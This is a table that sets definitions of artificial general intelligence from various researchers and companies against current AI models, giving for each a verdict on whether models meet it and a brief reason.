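| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad ability, even if unreliable | Yes | Models will attempt almost any task that a user can put into words. |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Yes | They gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023. |
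| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Not shown | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks, and the best model matches freelancers on only about two-fifths of projects. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points across ten mental abilities | Probably not | Models still rely on notes and files for lasting memory, which the authors regard as a workaround. |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the human median in all ten faculties | Unknown | Nobody has run the full set of tests. |
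| Legg: minimal AGI | Not quite | Models still fail some simple visual questions that most people get right. |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | No | Models did worse than people on METR's tasks that require judgment. |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | Models fail most freelance projects and can't do most physical jobs. |
| Altman in 2025: increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields | Yes | Models solve very hard problems in mathematics, programming and medicine. |
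| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No verdict | The scale has no threshold for AGI, and nobody can calculate the score. |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people, but only after far more training. |
| Amodei: powerful AI | No | It would have to outdo the most capable people at any computer task, including the freelance projects that models fail. |
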